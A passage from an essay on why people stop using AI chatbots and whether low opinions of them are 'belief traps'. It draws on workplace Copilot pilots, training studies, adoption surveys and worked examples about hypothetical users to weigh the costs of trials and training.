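Only the fall in usefulness is too large to put down to chance. The averages also hide many individual changes. Shoghli and colleagues sorted the employees by their first answers into 35 Skeptics, 70 Cautiously Positive users and 19 Champions. By the end, 14 of the Skeptics had become Cautiously Positive, while 13 of the Champions had dropped to a less enthusiastic group.

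Some of this movement would have happened even if nobody's opinion had changed. People's answers vary from day to day, and the group with the highest scores on one day includes some who were in an unusually good mood. That group will tend to score lower the next time, and the lowest group will tend to score higher. A comparison group of employees who answered both surveys without getting Copilot would have shown how much movement to expect. The questions also changed slightly, from what Copilot would do to what it had done, so employees may have judged it by a stricter standard the second time.

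If a government gives every student or citizen a paid chatbot subscription on the same day, nobody is left to compare them with. Starting in a random half of schools or towns, as Kremer and Miguel did with deworming drugs, would cost little and would show whether the scheme made people keep using the chatbot.

### Corrected overestimate or new trap?

A user's opinion of a tool can fall after a trial because it has become more accurate. Suppose Lena expects a chatbot to save her three minutes per use, but it really saves one, and her other numbers match Daniel's. After 40 typical uses, she estimates that it saves about 1.2 minutes. Her estimate has fallen by nearly two minutes, but it is now close to the truth, and she is right to keep using the chatbot. Daniel's estimate falls by only half a minute after a single bad result, yet that can be enough to make him drop a good tool.

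A corrected overestimate and a trap can therefore involve the same fall in belief. They differ in whether the belief has dropped below the value of the alternative and whether the person has seen enough results to justify it. Employees at the transport department planned to use Copilot as much as before, which suggests that most of them had ended up like Lena. They kept using it to summarise and write messages but used it less for charts, data and presentations, as people would if they were learning which tasks it did well.

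A trap is still possible within a single task. An employee who uses Copilot for email every day but went back to making charts by hand after it produced two bad ones is in the same position as Rosa. A manager could check by comparing each person's opinion of Copilot for a task with the number of times they have tried it for that task. If low opinions come mostly from people who tried once or twice, and people who tried 30 times think better of it, a trap is plausible but not certain, because people with unsuitable work would also have stopped early. Asking a random half of the early quitters to make ten more charts would settle the question.

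Evidence from software companies needs particular care here. *AI & Human Behaviour*, a guide by the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company that began inside the British government, reports that Microsoft studied 1,300 Copilot users and found that saving 11 minutes a day was enough for them to consider the tool valuable. After 11 weeks of consistent use, most said it had improved their productivity and enjoyment of work. But people who keep using a tool for 11 weeks are mostly those who like it, so this result would leave out employees who disliked Copilot and stopped in the second week.

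### Does training last?

Danish workers asked for training more often than any other remedy. A course could free people from a trap by making them use the tool, which gives them evidence of its value, and by teaching them to get better results, which raises its true value to them. The transport department provided a compulsory introduction of one to two hours, followed by weekly sessions, office hours and recorded tutorials. All the employees got Copilot and the training together, so the pilot cannot separate their effects.

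Courses seem to improve people's opinions of AI. The Behavioural Insights Team cites research by Google and the consultancy Public First in which training raised positive feeling towards AI by 22 percentage points among education workers, 13 among small and medium-sized businesses and 9 among trade union members. Google sells AI tools, so it has a commercial interest in this result. More positive feelings at the end of a course are also a poor guide to whether people will use a chatbot three months later.

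Randomised trials with a later follow-up are more convincing, but they have to measure whether people are still using the tools. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) reports one in a compulsory introductory programming course at a large North American university. In the eighth week, the researchers randomly assigned students to one of four kinds of instruction in how to use AI for learning, then tested them straight away and again about six weeks later. Brief instruction improved how students phrased requests to chatbots when they wanted to learn something. Students took the later test on paper in a supervised exam hall without AI, so it measured what they had learned but not whether they were still using chatbots.

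A test of the belief trap would have to follow people given the tool and a course, people given only the tool, and people given neither for several months after the help ended. If the course works by giving people experience, those who are simply made to use the tool should do as well as those who attend. If it works by teaching skill, only the course group should keep using the tool.

Voluntary courses may also miss the people who need them. Among the Danish workers who thought ChatGPT could save them a lot of time but did not plan to use it, 45% of women said they needed training, a larger share than among men. Yet when Humlum and Vestergaard offered information on how to use ChatGPT at work, men were more likely to sign up, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Humlum teaches. A belief trap would produce this pattern, because people who expect little from a tool will also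 expect little from a course about it.

Training cannot remove every obstacle. Yang, Öge and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 staff at a British university for *Multi-Level Barriers to Generative AI Adoption Across Disciplines and Professional Roles*. Academics outside science and engineering mainly mentioned ethical and cultural objections, such as threats to academic integrity. Scientists, engineers and administrative staff more often mentioned unclear rules and a lack of technical support. A lesson on writing better prompts would not address most of these complaints. Staff chose whether to answer the survey, so the results may not represent the whole university.

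### What employers can change

Employers can remove some of these obstacles by lifting a ban, paying for an approved tool or stating what staff may do with it. Bans may also affect women more than men. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a survey experiment with 514 Norwegian students in which women were more sensitive to a ban on ChatGPT. In their own data, women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work. The gap was still 12 points between men and women with the same tasks at the same workplace, so equal treatment by the employer would not close it.

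*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* reports that workers who say they clearly understand their employer's plan for AI are more likely to use AI often, even after allowing for differences such as age. A clear plan may encourage use, but people who use AI every day also have more reason to read the plan. The Behavioural Insights Team describes an experiment in hospital emergency departments that tested encouragement directly. The hospitals added several prompts to an AI tool that helps doctors make decisions, including a comparison with colleagues' use, and adoption rose from 21% to 39%. The pilot was small and tested the prompts together, so the separate effect of the comparison is unknown. Doctors may also have used the tool more to keep up with colleagues, without thinking any better of it.

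An employer that wants to correct employees' beliefs about AI has to keep them willing to experiment. *Barriers to GenAI Integration During Large-Scale Agile Transformation* (Moe, Berntzen and colleagues, 2026) studied TV 2, a Norwegian broadcaster with about 1,000 employees. One software team there had an enthusiast who used AI throughout his work and a colleague who distrusted it. After a fault in a live product was linked to AI-written code, the sceptic began checking the enthusiast's work more closely and others became reluctant to review it. The enthusiast eventually stopped promoting AI. The team agreed that AI would matter and picked several ideas to test, but tested none.

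This is a group-level trap, because the team lost its only active optimist as a result of one bad outcome. The fault may have been a fair warning about that code, but it was not evidence of how well AI would do on the ideas the team never tested. The case covers a single team, which the broadcaster chose as an example of stalled adoption, so it illustrates a mechanism but does not show how often it occurs.

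Differences within the same company can be just as large. At TV 2, 92% of staff who answered an internal survey in one editorial unit used AI, compared with 59% in another. Moe and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the kind of content each unit makes and partly to work culture. If content were the whole explanation, the second unit would be right to use AI less, and copying the first unit's habits would waste its time.

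### When the tool improves after the person has left

A low opinion of an early chatbot can be accurate at first and wrong a year or two later. This would probably be true of a programmer who rightly gave up AI during METR's first study.

The best-informed former users are the hardest to win back. Suppose Daniel's employer made him use an early chatbot 40 times, and it wasted an average of one minute per use. He correctly rates it at about −0.86 minutes per use and drops it. A new version then saves an average of one minute per use. If he treats his old results as evidence about the new version, he needs 39 typical uses before he rates it above zero. A colleague who quit the early version after four such results needs only three.

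Daniel can shorten this by allowing for changes in the tool. If he thinks its value may have risen or fallen by about a minute since he left, his old results count for much less, and four typical uses are enough. Telling him "this is a different product from the one you tried" may do little by itself, because his best guess of the tool's value would still be below zero, but it could make a forced trial work about ten times as fast.

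It would also help if people expected the tools to improve. If Daniel believed that chatbots improve by a tenth of a minute per use each month, he would return on his own after about nine months. Whether people hold such beliefs and act on them is an open question. Fossett et al. (2026, *Anticipating AI*) have registered a trial on how beliefs about technological progress affect decisions to learn, but are keeping its design confidential so that participants do not find out what it tests.

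Better versions have not brought young Americans back so far. *No, everyone is not using AI for everything*, by the search entrepreneur Gabriel Weinberg (yegg, 2026), quotes Gallup surveys of Generation Z. The share who never use AI was 21% in 2025 and 19% in 2026, although the models improved a great deal in between. The share who used it only monthly or every few months also barely changed, from 32% to 31%. These figures fit the idea that non-users do not notice improvement. They also fit growing hostility, since the share who said AI made them angry rose from 22% to 31%, and better answers would not change the mind of someone who objects on principle.

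Many people also judge AI by its free versions. *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the bank PNC found in its card data that about 2% of American households pay for an AI subscription. Bank of America put the figure at about 3% of its own customers. Some people have a paid version through work, but most American users have probably never used one. They may therefore judge the free version correctly but underrate the paid one. A free month of the paid version could correct that belief but have no lasting effect, because people who can't afford $20 a month would have to return to the free version.

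### AI that people never chose to try

Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so people see AI's work without deciding to use it. In 2026, 60% of American adults read such summaries and 49% used chatbots, according to *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026). At least 11% of adults therefore read AI summaries without using a chatbot. After Rosa gives up the chatbot and returns to her search engine, she may still get several AI answers a day.

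This weakens the first condition for a belief trap, that people learn about a tool only by choosing to use it. But the evidence is about a related product. A short summary of web pages gives Rosa little evidence of whether a chatbot can now write a friendly letter to a patient. If the summary is wrong, she may think less of chatbots, since people carry opinions about AI from one task to another. If she does not realise that AI wrote it, she will learn nothing about AI from it.

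AI in the search engine also improves the alternative to a chatbot. If Rosa's search engine answers her insurance questions as well as a chatbot would, she loses less by staying away from chatbots. If c rises above a chatbot's true value to her, she could leave a belief trap without using chatbots or changing her mind about them.

When software offers AI but doesn't show its results until asked, people still have to choose to try it. The Behavioural Insights Team asked people to find answers on British government web pages and randomly varied whether, and how, a chatbot appeared. Only 40% of those who saw the chatbot sent it a message. The share was 53% when it filled a whole page, and 31% and 26% in the two versions where it sat in a small box in the corner. The full-page layout therefore roughly doubled the number of people who got any evidence about the chatbot, at almost no cost. People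 who had used it were also considerably more willing to see the government use AI for similar tasks.

### Who should pay for another trial?

AI companies already have a reason to offer trials. The average subscription in PNC's data costs about $20 a month and lasts seven months, so a new subscriber brings in about $140. If a free month of the paid version costs the company $10 in computing, the offer covers its cost when one person in 14 subscribes, not counting the cost of serving those subscribers. Microsoft would also have gained from trials of Bing, since people whom Allcott and colleagues paid to use it came to like it better.

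Companies will still offer too few trials of some kinds. They aim trials at people who are likely to pay, who may not be the people who would gain the most. Competitors also get part of the benefit, because someone who learns from one company's trial that chatbots are useful may subscribe to another's. Companies have no reason to help people who overrate AI, and the free versions they already offer don't help people who have decided not to try them.

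Trials take up working time. A follow-up study of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that Danish users of AI chatbots were saving an average of 3% of their working time two years after ChatGPT's launch. That is about 50 hours in a working year of 1,700 hours. An employer that puts every non-user through a two-hour trial recovers the time within a year if the trial brings back at least 4% of them. For a ten-hour course, the figure is 20%. Both figures are probably too low, because people tend to fall into traps over tools that are only slightly better for them, so those who come back would save less time than the average user. The shortest trials take the least time, but they give people too few results to change a low opinion.

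The gains to workers are less clear. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation, and could rule out effects larger than 1%. A worker who returns to AI may find the job easier but is unlikely to earn more, at least in the first two years. This strengthens the case for employers to fund trials themselves and weakens the case for a public subsidy intended to raise pay.

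People who have good reasons to decline AI tools gain nothing from being pushed to use them. In studies that the Behavioural Insights Team cites, between 11% and 39% of participants opposed particular uses of AI, such as AI-generated art or companionship. For three of the four uses studied, the objections were moral, and opponents said they would not change their minds even if the use proved beneficial. A compulsory trial would waste these people's time and probably increase their resentment.

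Pushing some people to use AI can also pressure others to use it. Among parents who had read only the good news about AI, 44% would have preferred a world in which no students used it, rising to 57% among those who had also read about the risk. The same parents were willing to pay more for AI as more teenagers used it. Giving free chatbots to half the teenagers in a state could therefore lead other families to buy them, even if they would prefer that no students had them. The rise in recorded use would look like success even though no mistaken beliefs had been corrected.

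Asking people how many times they have used the tool, and when they last used it, would spare many of them an unnecessary trial. Someone who used the current version 50 times last month and then stopped has probably judged it correctly, but someone who tried the tool twice in 2023, as Rosa might have, knows very little about it now. An employer that offered trials first to people like her would spend less, and would learn from their later use whether a low opinion of the tool had been holding them back.
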